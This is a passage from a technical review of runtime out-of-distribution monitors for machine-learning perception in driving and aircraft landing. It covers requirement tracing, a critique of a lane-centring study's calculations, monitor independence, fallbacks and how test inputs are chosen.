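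Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements for such a network cannot exist, because engineers cannot break a task like "recognise a pedestrian" down into steps precise enough to program. They propose to replace the low-level requirements with the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings, which the training software needs to produce the network.

The engineers add what they call a domain coverage model to link data to requirements. A requirement to recognise obstacles in towns applies to every image in a set of town scenes, so linking each image to it would not justify including any particular image. They therefore divide "town" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and link each image to a part. The division is too coarse to justify individual images if too many belong to one part, and too fine for the data to cover if almost none do.

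Engineers find the architecture and training settings by trial and error, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking each version to the previous one and to a measured improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by delivering the last version and claiming it was the first attempt.

A safety conference rejected their paper, and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that links between requirements and training data provide no confidence that the trained network meets the requirements. The objection seems right, because such a link explains why an image is in the data set but does not show what the network learned from it.

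Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, also treat training data as a kind of detailed requirement. Requirements on the model, the data or both must, under their rule, cover every subsystem requirement allocated to a learned component. An assessor can check this coverage for gaps much as with conventional code, but only test results can show that the component meets the requirements. An OoD detector adds one more item to trace, the threshold, which engineers choose themselves and can therefore justify directly.

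### How practitioners specify data and monitors

Engineers in industry describe the same break. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) identified 17 challenges from interviews with ten people, eight from companies that use machine learning in safety-critical systems and two academic researchers with industrial experience.

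Several of these concern data requirements that are too vague to follow. One interviewee pointed out that a requirement for images to contain a road doesn't specify what properties the road should have. Another was told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Six of the ten said they had no requirements for the variety of the data or no criteria for its completeness. Some companies selected data by unwritten habits.

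Five interviewees had difficulty defining the metrics and limits that a runtime monitor should use. Four could see only the main model's inputs and outputs. In one case the reason was a supplier's trade secrets: "Why is it a black box? That's not our choice." Such secrecy rules out any detector that needs the model's internal values.

One interviewee was concerned that a monitor also discards correct detections. Another objected that safety now depended on the monitor instead of the model, when it should depend on both together. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, partly because this could make the monitor faster and less restrictive.

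Ten interviews can show that these problems occur but not how common they are. The companies' contacts proposed the candidates for interview, and five of the eight quotations on monitors come from one person, who develops and tests automated driving functions. A longer article, *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024), relates the challenges to architectural decisions, but it extends the earlier analysis and does not independently confirm it.

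A larger survey, *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), covers 91 practitioners and mentions the extra work of learning, integrating and configuring monitoring tools. It is about machine learning products in general, so it has little on how practitioners derive a detector's limits from a hazard.

In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found few concrete solutions for tracing requirements to learned components. One method they reviewed connects six kinds of model in a matrix without explaining why the connected items belong together. They recommend satisfaction arguments, which are written explanations of why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level one.

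### The York lane-centring study

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety requirements to a hazard for a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane. A network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's sideways position, and a controller steers. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe the study as the first detailed one of its kind. It gives requirements and the reasons for them, but no trained model or test results.

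The hazard is that the car leaves its lane or collides with something. The system requirement is that the car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. From this the researchers derive two requirements for the perception system:

- The error in the estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. (A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 0.95 m to spare on each side.)
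- If the network finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

At the next level, the study equates 0.94 seconds with 94 inputs, which implies 100 frames per second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 m.

To pass these limits on to the network, the researchers first try EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a widely used set of sentence patterns for requirements. The EARS requirement is roughly that, when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the tracker. A network that placed every marking two metres too far left would comply, because the sentence has no slot for how accurate the output must be, or how often or for how long it may be wrong.

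They therefore use a longer template:

> [context] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

The context is the part of the ODD in which the requirement applies, and the input number is how many consecutive frames testers evaluate it over. For the lane detector, the metric is the sideways error, the acceptance criterion is 0.66 m, and the input number is 143 frames. The confidence field is for uncertainty about the requirement itself, including its failure probability, but the researchers leave its use to later work.

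Other proposals include elements that this template lacks. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes attaching to each software safety requirement a specification of the data and the strongest partial description of the behaviour that engineers can write. For a detector, a partial description might be that it must reject a completely black frame. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) recommends stating requirements as guarantees that hold whenever certain assumptions about the environment are true.

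Finally, the York researchers turn the component's requirements into thresholds that a developer can check on a data set. The accuracy must be at least 0.889, the recall (the share of real markings that the network finds) above 0.910, and the precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995. The mean squared error of correct detections must be below "0.66 m".

The engineers pair each requirement with partial operational domains, which are subsets of the operational design domain (ODD) such as sunny or rainy weather. Together, these subsets must cover every part of the ODD that affects the network. The engineers also record any property they judge irrelevant, such as air temperature, so that an assessor can tell it was left out deliberately.

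### Checking the derivation

The study's trace table links every requirement to the paragraph that justifies it. This lets a reader check each step, and several of the steps fail.

The accuracy figure starts from a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the probability that the network fails throughout 143 frames. Because successive frames resemble each other, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that failure becomes more likely as it persists, by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They report that the failure rate per frame must then be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They do not print the formula, but the following product reproduces their figure, with p as the failure rate in the first frame:

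$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} \left(p \cdot 1.05^{\,i}\right) < 6 \times 10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.027$$

Each factor should be the probability that a frame fails after all the earlier ones have failed. With p = 0.027, however, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 frames and the last one is about 27, so they cannot be probabilities. Other readings of the same assumptions lead to very different limits:

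| How failures persist over 143 frames | Highest failure rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Every frame fails independently | 0.86 |
| The probability grows by 5% per frame and stops at 1 | 0.24 |
| The probability grows by 5% per frame without a ceiling | 0.027 |
| A single failure probability grows by 5% per frame and must end below the limit | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The growth factor is also doubtful. In the model, a failure in one frame raises the chance of failure in the next only slightly, to about 2.8%. But at 100 frames per second the next image is almost identical, so if worn paint makes the network fail on one frame, the network will very probably fail on the next.

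The units also don't match, because the perception requirement limits failures per hour, while the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a run of 143 frames. An hour at 100 frames per second contains about 2,500 runs. If each run is allowed to fail with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, about 300 times the allowed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹.

The researchers then lower the required accuracy from the computed 0.973 to 0.889. They say they balanced the result against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", but they show no calculation. The change roughly quadruples the permitted error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%. Other parts of the system may well justify this, since a tracker can smooth out many errors, but the requirement would have to state how much the tracker contributes. Validation results are a poor reason to relax a safety requirement, because the limit then depends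 on what the model achieved.

The recall and precision figures come from two limits. At most 2.7% of frames may be wrong, and at most 79.8% may contain no detection, correct or false. The 79.8% follows from the 94-frame rule only if frames fail independently, which contradicts the growth assumption. The two limits also do not produce the stated figures. They would allow a recall of 0.88, for example if 20.2% of frames contained a correctly detected marking and 2.7% a missed one. Conversely, on a road where every frame contains markings, a network with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 is wrong on about 9.4% of frames, far above the 2.7% limit. Its accuracy is then about 0.906, and it cannot be lower on any other road. The accuracy requirement is therefore redundant, because any network that meets the recall and precision requirements also meets it.

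The last requirement compares a squared error with a length. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the 0.66 m the tracker can tolerate. An average can also hide a few very large errors.

The paper is short and defers its full derivations to later work, which may close some of these gaps. Until then, other projects can adopt its structure but should not copy its numbers. The failed checks also support using the structure, because readers could not have checked a requirement of 0.889 stated on its own.

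### From a hazard budget to a miss rate

The York study does not include an OoD detector. Dario and colleagues list translating system safety properties into criteria for learned components as an open challenge for monitors. But the arithmetic is simple once engineers have set a budget, as an invented example for the same car illustrates.

Suppose the hazard analysis allows at most 10⁻³ wrong accepted outputs per input. Tests show that wrong outputs inside the ODD, after the detector has done its work, already use 6 × 10⁻⁴ of this. The remaining 4 × 10⁻⁴ is available for inputs outside the ODD. Let q be the share of inputs outside the ODD, m the detector's miss rate on them, and e the main model's error rate on the missed ones. The budget then requires

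$$6 \times 10^{-4} + q \cdot m \cdot e \le 10^{-3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \le \frac{4 \times 10^{-4}}{q \cdot e}.$$

If 1% of inputs are outside the ODD and the main model errs on 40% of them, the miss rate may be at most 0.10. In 100,000 inputs, 1,000 are outside the ODD, the detector accepts 100 of these, and 40 of the accepted outputs are wrong. Another 60 wrong outputs come from inside the ODD, which brings the total to the permitted 100.

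This calculation assumes that the main model does no worse on the missed inputs than on the others outside the ODD, which may well be false. A detector that uses the main model's own features tends to miss inputs whose features look familiar, and those may be the ones the main model gets wrong. The model could be wrong on 400 of the 1,000 inputs overall but on 80 of the 100 that the detector misses, which would make e 0.8 and lower the limit to 0.05. If the engineers know nothing about e, they have to assume it is 1, and the limit is 0.04.

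The limit also depends on how often the car leaves its ODD. If snow raises the share of out-of-ODD inputs from 1% to 5% for a month, a miss rate of 0.05 is too high for that month. With e = 0.8, it would have to be 0.01. A yearly average can hide this, so the safety analysis has to specify the period and the roads to which the budget applies.

With several named conditions outside the ODD, each receives part of the budget:

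$$\sum_s q_s \cdot \alpha_s \cdot e_s \le 4 \times 10^{-4}$$

Here αₛ is the highest miss rate allowed under condition s. If fog accounts for 0.6% of inputs and the main model errs on half of the fog inputs that the detector misses, a limit of 0.08 for fog uses 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the total allowed rate of undetected errors. Snow, with 0.4% of inputs and an error rate of 80% on those missed, can then have a limit of 0.05.

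In the York template, the requirement for e = 0.8 would be that on motorways, when an input lies outside the ODD, the detector's miss rate, measured over single frames, shall not exceed 0.05, with 95% confidence. The slot for a failure probability stays empty because the miss rate is already a probability. The 95% confidence applies to the test result and determines how many test frames the engineers need.

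A per-frame budget does not limit how long a failure lasts. If fog causes the detector to miss in one frame, it will probably do so in the next hundred, so the car also needs a limit on consecutive misses, such as the York limit of 143 frames.

False alarms can also create a hazard in this system. If the tracker treats a rejected frame as one without markings, it must extrapolate, and it is allowed to do so for only 0.94 seconds. After 94 rejections in a row, the driver has to take over. The limit on false alarms can therefore be traced to the hazard of an unexpected handover.

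### A trace table for the detector

The table below continues the invented example with e = 0.4. Each row lists the items above it that it follows from, with the reason.

| Item | Content | Follows from | Reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard H | The car leaves its lane because the controller follows wrong lane positions | – | Hazard analysis |
| System requirement S | At most 10⁻³ wrong accepted outputs per input | H | Analysis of how many wrong frames the tracker tolerates |
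| Allocation B | 6 × 10⁻⁴ of this for inputs inside the ODD | S | Test of main model and detector together |
| Assumption Q | 1% of inputs lie outside the ODD | H | Weather and road records |
| Assumption E | The main model errs on at most 40% of missed inputs | H | Earlier test of the main model outside the ODD |
| Detector requirement R | Miss rate outside the ODD at most 0.10 | S, B, Q, E | 4 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ (0.01 × 0.4) |
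| Development data D | 8,000 frames, each with a recorded weather condition | R | Every named condition outside the ODD is present |
| Threshold T | Reject if the score exceeds 0.31 | R, D | Miss rate of 6% on a part of D not used for training |
| Test set V | 3,000 frames outside the ODD | R | Other roads and dates than in D |
| Result | 210 frames accepted (7%), of which the main model is wrong on 168 (80%) | V, T | Test report with software and data versions |

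The detector's miss rate of 7% meets its requirement, so a team that kept only the requirement and the result would have reported a pass. But the main model was wrong on 80% of the missed frames, so assumption E is false. Inputs outside the ODD therefore contribute 0.01 × 0.07 × 0.8 = 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, which brings the total to 1.16 × 10⁻³ and exceeds the budget. The limit on the miss rate should have been 5%.

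An assessor can also work backward, tracing the threshold of 0.31 to a miss rate and the miss rate to the hazard. SMIRK's threshold cannot be traced to a tolerable miss rate, because it depends on how many outliers the validation set contained. Someone who wanted to change that threshold could not tell from how it was set which safety limit the change might break.

The assumptions need owners, as the requirements do, because they can be wrong. Weather records may understate how often the car drives in fog, or drivers may use the function on roads that its designers never considered. Hodge and colleagues recommend logging violations during operation that would invalidate the safety case. For this detector, those include a rise in the share of inputs outside the ODD.

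Inconsistent weather labels can also weaken the link between the test set and the requirement. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. Deciding whether a frame shows light or heavy snow is probably no easier. If the ODD includes light snow, inconsistent labels change which frames count as misses, and so change the measured miss rate. The test set therefore needs a written labelling rule, ideally based on a measured quantity such as visibility in metres.

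## Which design principles of safety-critical software carry over?

In conventional safety-critical software, a protective function should be simpler than the component it checks, independent of it and different in design. It should respond within a fixed time, and a rejection should lead to a state that the designers have defined as safe. Each of these principles applies only partly to OoD detectors. Independence is the hardest to achieve, because a detector needs information about the main model to judge whether the model's output can be trusted.

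### A checker simpler than the doer

In conventional software, a steering checker can be a few lines of code that compare each command with a fixed limit, so engineers can review every line. They cannot review a detector this way if it is itself a neural network.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) excludes neural detectors from its method of describing an ODD because engineers would have to train and assure such a detector separately, and it would need an ODD of its own. That ODD would presumably need a monitor too, and the chain of monitors would end only at a check that people can verify directly.

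The runway system of Dario and colleagues includes two checks of this kind. One, a position check, accepts an image only if six measurements from the aircraft's navigation sensors are all within fixed ranges. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8° and no more than 4° to either side. Roll and yaw must be within 10° of zero, and pitch must be between −8° and 0°.

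An appearance check uses the image itself:

1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the saturation, the entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a bounded range, to the values of each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example 1%.
4. In operation, compute the same four properties and reject the image if any of them is outside its limits.

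A reviewer can recalculate each step and easily estimate the false alarm rate. If the limits cut off 1% at each end and the four properties varied independently, the check would reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%, of ordinary images.

Simple checks can still be wrong. Hodge and colleagues mention software that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. If an ODD excludes temperatures below 0 °C, a check with this fault would read 23 °F (−5 °C) as 23 °C and accept an icy road. But a reviewer can find this mistake by inspecting one interface, and can't find a mistake in a network's weights that way.

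Separate limits also ignore combinations. Sunlit fog may be no brighter than some training images and have no fewer edges than others, although no training image was both so bright and so featureless. The method of Christensen and colleagues can represent such combinations without a neural network. It places a bell-shaped function αᵢ around each recorded operating condition, with the value 1 at that condition and values close to 0 far away. For a new condition x, it combines all N functions:

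$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two recorded conditions contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the others contribute nothing, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The check accepts x if α reaches a threshold, which engineers set from held-out data and a documented limit on false exclusions. The same data always produce the same boundary, regardless of order.

All these checks use a few quantities with a known meaning, so the system still needs a learned detector to recognise unfamiliar objects.

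### Independence and common causes

Two components fail independently if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables both, as when two computers lose a shared power supply. Independence matters because it lets engineers multiply failure rates.

In the lane-centring example, the main model could be wrong on 40% of all inputs outside the ODD but on 80% of those that the detector misses. Multiplying the two components' failure rates would then give only half the true risk. Engineers can find such a dependence by counting the test frames on which both components fail. This needs no extra data, so they have little reason to assume independence.

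Hodge and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a detector. A filter is part of the main model and uses its internal features. This is efficient because only one algorithm runs, but the filter's performance is tightly coupled to the model's. A wrapper is a second algorithm placed around the model. It can make independent predictions but is often specific to one model.

These labels are a poor guide to how independent a detector is. In the same review, the wrappers include a method that measures the Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features. The filters include Borg and colleagues' detector, which uses the reconstruction error of a separate network. It is safer to list everything the detector and the main model share.

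**Shared features.** Let h(x) be the features that the main model computes from an image x. The model's output is some function c of these features, and a built-in detector's score is another function g of them:

$$f(x) = c(h(x)), \qquad s(x) = g(h(x)).$$

Two images with the same features receive the same output and the same score, whatever g is. For example, a person in a grey coat in front of a grey wall may produce almost the same features as the wall alone. The model then reports no pedestrian, and the detector does not flag the image. A threshold strict enough to reject this image would also reject ordinary walls. Hodge and colleagues call the underlying problem a feature gap, meaning that very different kinds of object can share a texture or shape.

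Disturbances to the image can also affect both the model and its monitor. Dario and colleagues observe that monitors using the model's internals are sensitive to whatever disturbs the model. On their noisiest images, such a monitor stopped only about 6% of the model's errors.

**Shared training data.** SMIRK's detector has its own features but was trained on the same images as the main model. If those images contain no snow, the model may fail in snow, but the detector is also more likely to flag snow as out-of-distribution, so the gap is not necessarily a problem.

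Contaminated training data are more dangerous. If some snowy images with unlabelled pedestrians get into the training set, the model learns to ignore people in snow and the detector learns to treat snow as normal. Hodge and colleagues therefore warn that detectors of this type need training data free of out-of-distribution images.

Training the detector on entirely different data would not solve this, because the detector needs to learn what the main model was trained on. A detector trained on another company's images that include snow would accept snow even if the main model had never encountered it. Different people can still clean and label the data for the two components, and testers can use data that neither component has used.

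A detector can fail at the same time as the model it monitors if they share inputs or hardware. A dirty lens affects every component that uses the camera. If software removes noise from an image before the model and the detector receive it, it may also remove the evidence that the camera is failing, so the detector should probably get the raw image. A processor fault can corrupt both results if they run on the same chip.

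### The case for reading the model's internals

A good argument against full separation is that the detector then cannot account for mistakes specific to the model it monitors. If engineers train the same network twice from different random starting weights, the two copies will make somewhat different mistakes. A detector that uses only the image and is not adjusted to either copy gives the same result for both, so it must be wrong about one of them wherever one copy is right and the other wrong. It also cannot detect a memory fault that changes the model's calculation but not the image.

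By this argument, a detector needs information about the particular model, but that information doesn't have to come from inside the model. Engineers could train a separate network to predict the model's errors from images, although they would need many examples of errors and would have to repeat the work after retraining the model. Comparing the model's output with radar can also expose a mistake. Still, internal features are available for every input with almost no extra computation, which is a strong reason to use them.

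The box-abstraction monitor is a simple way to use them. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build it for a classifier in three steps:

1. For each class, run the training images through the network and collect the features from a late layer, keeping only images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Group similar feature vectors, adding groups until another one brings little improvement.
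3. For each group, record the lowest and highest value of every feature. These limits form a box.

In operation, the network predicts a class, and the monitor rejects the prediction if the new feature vector lies in none of that class's boxes.

A small example from the paper uses two features and one box per class. Four training images of one class give the vectors (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns this class to a new image with the vector (0.45, 0.50), the monitor accepts the prediction. It would reject the prediction if the vector were (0.60, 0.50).

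For d features, each box needs only 2d numbers, and a reviewer can see which feature caused a rejection. The monitor never rejects an image that engineers used to build its boxes. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) defines a more general version that has several boxes and requires every side of each box to lie close to some training vector.

A vector outside all the boxes differs from every recorded vector, but one inside a box may still come from an unfamiliar object. In the example, the monitor accepts (0.31, 0.50), which lies in a corner of the box where there are no training vectors. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) illustrates the general problem that a combination of features can be abnormal even when each feature is within its normal range. The Mahalanobis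 distance accounts for such relations between features.

One unusual training image can also widen a box greatly. In the example, the other class has a box from 0 to 0.04 for its first feature. One more image with the value 0.90 would make the box more than 20 times as wide, unless the grouping step gave that image its own box.

Henzinger and colleagues suggest enlarging a box if false alarms fall just outside it, and collecting more training data if they fall far from it. Both changes make the monitor accept more inputs, so engineers need to measure its miss rate again.

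Dario and colleagues adapt the method to runway detection by recording features only for detections that match a real runway. Their monitor therefore has nothing to check if the main model finds no runway. The boxes are simple, but nobody has specified what the features in them represent.

### Checking for features that people can recognise

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, published in May 2026, tries to give such features a meaning. Its main model locates the four corners of a runway in an image. The model divides the image into 256 patches and represents each as a vector of 384 numbers. An algorithm then finds 512 directions, called atoms, and approximates each patch's vector as a combination of at most eight of them.

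The researchers sort the atoms using runway images from two simulators and two satellite services. An atom that is active about equally often in all four sources counts as content, because it probably corresponds to something they share, such as runway markings. An atom that is active mainly in one or two sources counts as style, such as a simulator's colours. They set the threshold so that half the atoms fall into each group. Content atoms account for 82% of the influence on the predicted corners.

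The monitor records which atoms are active in a summary of the image, weighted towards the patches that determine the prediction. With aⱼ = 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability that the image contains the necessary features is

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Bigr), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0,$$

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Since b cannot be positive, p is at most 0.5 when no relevant atom is active. Each active atom can only raise it. The monitor thus distrusts the model until it finds evidence in its favour, which is a sensible default for a safety check.

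The fitted version uses the 34 atoms mentioned earlier, of which 78% are content atoms. Its AUROC of 0.96 measures how well it distinguishes image sections that contain a runway from sections in which all four corners are out of view. This is much easier than recognising when the model has misplaced the corners of a visible runway. The model's median error is 1.9 pixels but its mean error is 4.4, so it makes large errors on some images. According to the paper, an error above two pixels can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres. The experiment does not test whether the monitor rejects the images with large errors.

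There are other reasons for caution:

- The researchers found the atoms using the 47,472 test images, so the images used to evaluate the monitor were not entirely new to it.
- A second version of the model, trained from scratch, had a median error of 3.2 pixels but relied on content atoms almost as much (80%). A high share of content therefore doesn't explain why one model is more accurate.
- If all four image sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies counts as content. The researchers acknowledge this, and it is a common cause of the kind that shared training data create.

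The method's one advantage over the box monitor is that it can report which recognisable feature is missing. However, it is still a built-in detector, so if a motorway activates the same atoms as a runway, the model and the monitor will both be wrong.

### Diversity, and limits that a camera cannot see

Safety engineers sometimes have two teams write the same function with different algorithms, hoping the two versions make different mistakes. For detectors, using different information is probably more effective than using a different algorithm, because two networks with different designs can still fail on the same blurred image. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists four ways to find perception errors when the true answer is unavailable. The examples of undetected errors below are illustrative.

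| Method | Example | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Compare the camera's detections with those of another sensor | A pedestrian hidden from both sensors by a parked van |
| Domain knowledge | Reject an object whose movement violates the laws of physics | A false detection that moves plausibly |
| Consistency over time | Flag a car that vanishes between two frames | A car that the model misses in every frame |
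| Model internals | Use a box-abstraction monitor | An unfamiliar object with familiar features |

*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) combines two of these principles. Its monitor compares detected objects with the characteristics of objects in existing datasets, and tracks them across consecutive images even if the model changes their label. If the model labels a pedestrian as a bicycle for one frame, the monitor still treats the pedestrian as one object with an inconsistent label.

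Some ODD limits, such as the restriction to Munich that Cheng and colleagues describe, require a different sensor. If a street in Munich looks the same as one in Hamburg, a detector that receives only the image must either accept both, which violates the ODD in Hamburg, or reject both, which raises a false alarm in Munich. More training images would help with landmarks but not with ordinary streets, because images of those don't show which city they are in.

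The position check uses data from a satellite receiver, so it cannot detect changes that affect only the images. When Dario and colleagues added fog and noise to their runway images, the recorded position stayed the same. Their operational design domain (ODD) also requires clear weather, but the position check does not monitor that condition, and the dataset has no weather measurements.

The additional sensor must be accurate enough for the limit it checks. At 3 nautical miles, the sideways limit of 4° corresponds to about 390 m, so an error of a few metres hardly matters. At 0.08 nautical miles the limit is about 10 m, and the same error could change the decision. If an airline uses camera-based landing as a backup for satellite navigation, jamming the satellite signal would also be a common cause, because it would switch on the backup and disable its position check at the same time.

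### Bounded response time

A correct rejection is useless if it arrives after the car has acted. For conventional software, engineers establish the longest time a function can take and check that it meets its deadline. For a detector, they also have to count the frames it needs to decide.

The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues considers a car that processes 10 images per second and fails to perceive an object from time t onward. If a monitor notices the error only at t + Δ, the car has kept moving throughout Δ. The distance d to the object must satisfy

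$$d \ge vT + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration and T is the total delay before the brakes take effect. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 8 m/s², braking alone takes 25 m. If the object is 40 m away, 15 m remain, or 0.75 seconds. A consistency check that waits for five frames uses 0.5 seconds of this, leaving 0.25 seconds for the computation and for the brakes to respond.

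The computing time of a simple monitor is easy to bound. A box monitor with 512 features and 10 boxes needs at most 10,240 comparisons. Other methods need more computation. ODIN, a detector that the tutorial describes, calculates how to change the image to increase the model's confidence and then runs the network again on the changed image. The bell-shaped functions of Christensen and colleagues take longer to evaluate as engineers add recorded conditions.

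The position and appearance checks can finish before the main model starts, but a monitor of internal features has to wait for the model to compute them. Designers also need a rule for when a detector misses its deadline. The safest rule is usually to treat a missing answer as a rejection, provided the fallback can handle it.

### What happens after a rejection

Many conventional systems have an obvious safe state. When a railway signal fails, it turns red and the train stops. When a detector rejects an input, it only withholds information, and the designers have to decide what the system does without it. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is itself a hazard.

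The usual fallbacks are to alert a person or reduce performance. Hodge and colleagues describe another, in which a system calculates which states a vehicle could soon reach and gives control to a separate safety controller before any of them becomes unsafe. FORTRESS uses large pretrained models to devise a fallback for a robot while it is running, and treats the plan as safe if it is not close to a known failure. This may help in situations that nobody anticipated, but it makes the fallback depend on another learned component, and a plan that leads to an unknown kind of failure could pass the test.

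The fallback must also work without the input that the detector rejected. If fog makes the camera unusable, the vehicle cannot rely on that camera to find the hard shoulder when it pulls over.

The availability requirement should limit how often rejections lead to a handover, as well as the average false alarm rate. At 10 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 5% produces 1,800 false alarms per hour, and no driver could take over each time. If the system asks for a handover only after five rejections in a row, and false alarms are independent, they cause a handover about once every 90 hours. But if low sun causes false alarms for a minute, the detector may reject 600 frames in a row, and the driver has to take over every sunny evening. The average false alarm rate does not distinguish these two cases.

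In patchy fog, the detector's score may keep crossing the threshold, and control would pass back and forth between car and driver. Designers can prevent this by requiring a longer period of accepted frames, perhaps 30 seconds, before the automatic function resumes.

A fallback can also lead back to the problem that triggered it. If a detector rejects runway images because of low sun, the crew may abort the landing and fly another approach. Unless they change runway or use another landing aid, they will face the same low sun again and have less fuel.

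The danger for a fleet of driverless cars is that many will need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each call a remote operator once every 10 hours, for three minutes. On average, five calls are in progress, so 10 operators might normally be enough. But if fog causes 200 cars to reject their images within a few minutes, most will have to wait, possibly in a traffic lane.

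## How should test inputs for a detector be chosen?

A detector matters most for inputs its developers did not foresee, but they have to build its test set from inputs they thought of or happened to record. A test with 50 kinds of foreign object measures how the detector handles those 50 kinds, and the result may not carry over to others. Developers can reduce this problem but not remove it by drawing some test inputs from a process that does not depend on their imagination. They also need to check that the test inputs are labelled correctly, which is harder than it sounds.

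### Four sources of test inputs

| Source | What a test can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Field data recorded outside the ODD | How the detector handles real examples, and how often they occur | Conditions that never occurred during recording |
| Artificial corruptions | How severe a disturbance must be before the detector rejects the image | Whether real fog or a real camera fault has the same effect |
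| Images from other datasets | How the detector handles many kinds of unfamiliar object | Whether it recognises the object as unfamiliar or only the camera and style |
| Generated inputs | Weaknesses that an automatic search can find | Whether the input could occur, and what its correct label is |

Corruptions give engineers the most control. Engineers can add artificial fog to 1,000 labelled frames at ten increasing densities and find the density at which the detector rejects half of them. The labels stay valid as long as a person could still recognise the objects. However, real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and scatters headlamp light, and simulating it with a uniform grey layer reproduces neither effect. Corruptions are more convincing as a test of equipment faults. Hodge and colleagues list blurred images and vibration from a worn sensor mounting among the causes of covariate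 shift, and a fleet of well-maintained cars will rarely record either.

When test images come from other datasets, the results depend on how closely the foreign objects resemble the known ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) sorted foreign images by this resemblance. For a model that knows dogs, cats and horses, a fox or a zebra counts as near. The study found that models overlook far objects more often, but more often mistake near ones for known classes. SMIRK's cubes and cones look little like pedestrians, so they are probably an easy test.

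A detector can also score well on such images merely by telling the two collections apart. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) raises this objection even to test sets whose makers inspected every image by hand. It instead looks for foreign images inside the ordinary collection, since photographs from the same source are less likely to differ in style. An earlier relabelling of 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large public collection, had found 2,597 that belong to none of its 1,000 classes.

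### Sampling from a fleet

Cheng and colleagues propose taking test inputs from ordinary driving. A manufacturer first installs the sensors for a driver assistance function, which owners may use in all reasonable situations. Cars with the same configuration record data for an extended period, such as a year. The manufacturer later upgrades the function to automated driving and restricts its ODD, for example to exclude snow. The recordings contain snowy frames because owners were free to drive in snow, so engineers can count how many of those frames the detector accepts.

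The fleet's cars record these inputs when they encounter them, so engineers don't have to imagine examples such as a wardrobe lying on the motorway. The recordings also help engineers estimate how often the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), which the permitted miss rate depends on. But Cheng and colleagues report no experiment, and several of their assumptions may not hold.

The recordings cover one year and one group of owners. The winter may have been mild, and owners may have stayed at home during blizzards. The upgrade also changes how often the system is used in each condition. Drivers will leave the automated function off if it is already snowing, so it will encounter snow mainly when snow starts to fall during a drive. Snow might make up 5% of the recorded frames but only 0.5% of the frames during automated driving. Engineers should therefore use the fleet's recordings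 to measure the miss rate under each condition, and estimate separately how often each condition will occur.

Cheng and colleagues also assume that the camera forms images without errors, so the test excludes dirty lenses and failing sensors. Engineers have to test for these faults with corrupted images or deliberately damaged equipment.

Rare events are a bigger problem because a test fleet may never record them. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they record 365,000 hours in a year. An event that happens once in a million hours has about a 69% chance of never appearing in those recordings. When a million cars use the finished function for an hour a day, the same event will happen about once a day.

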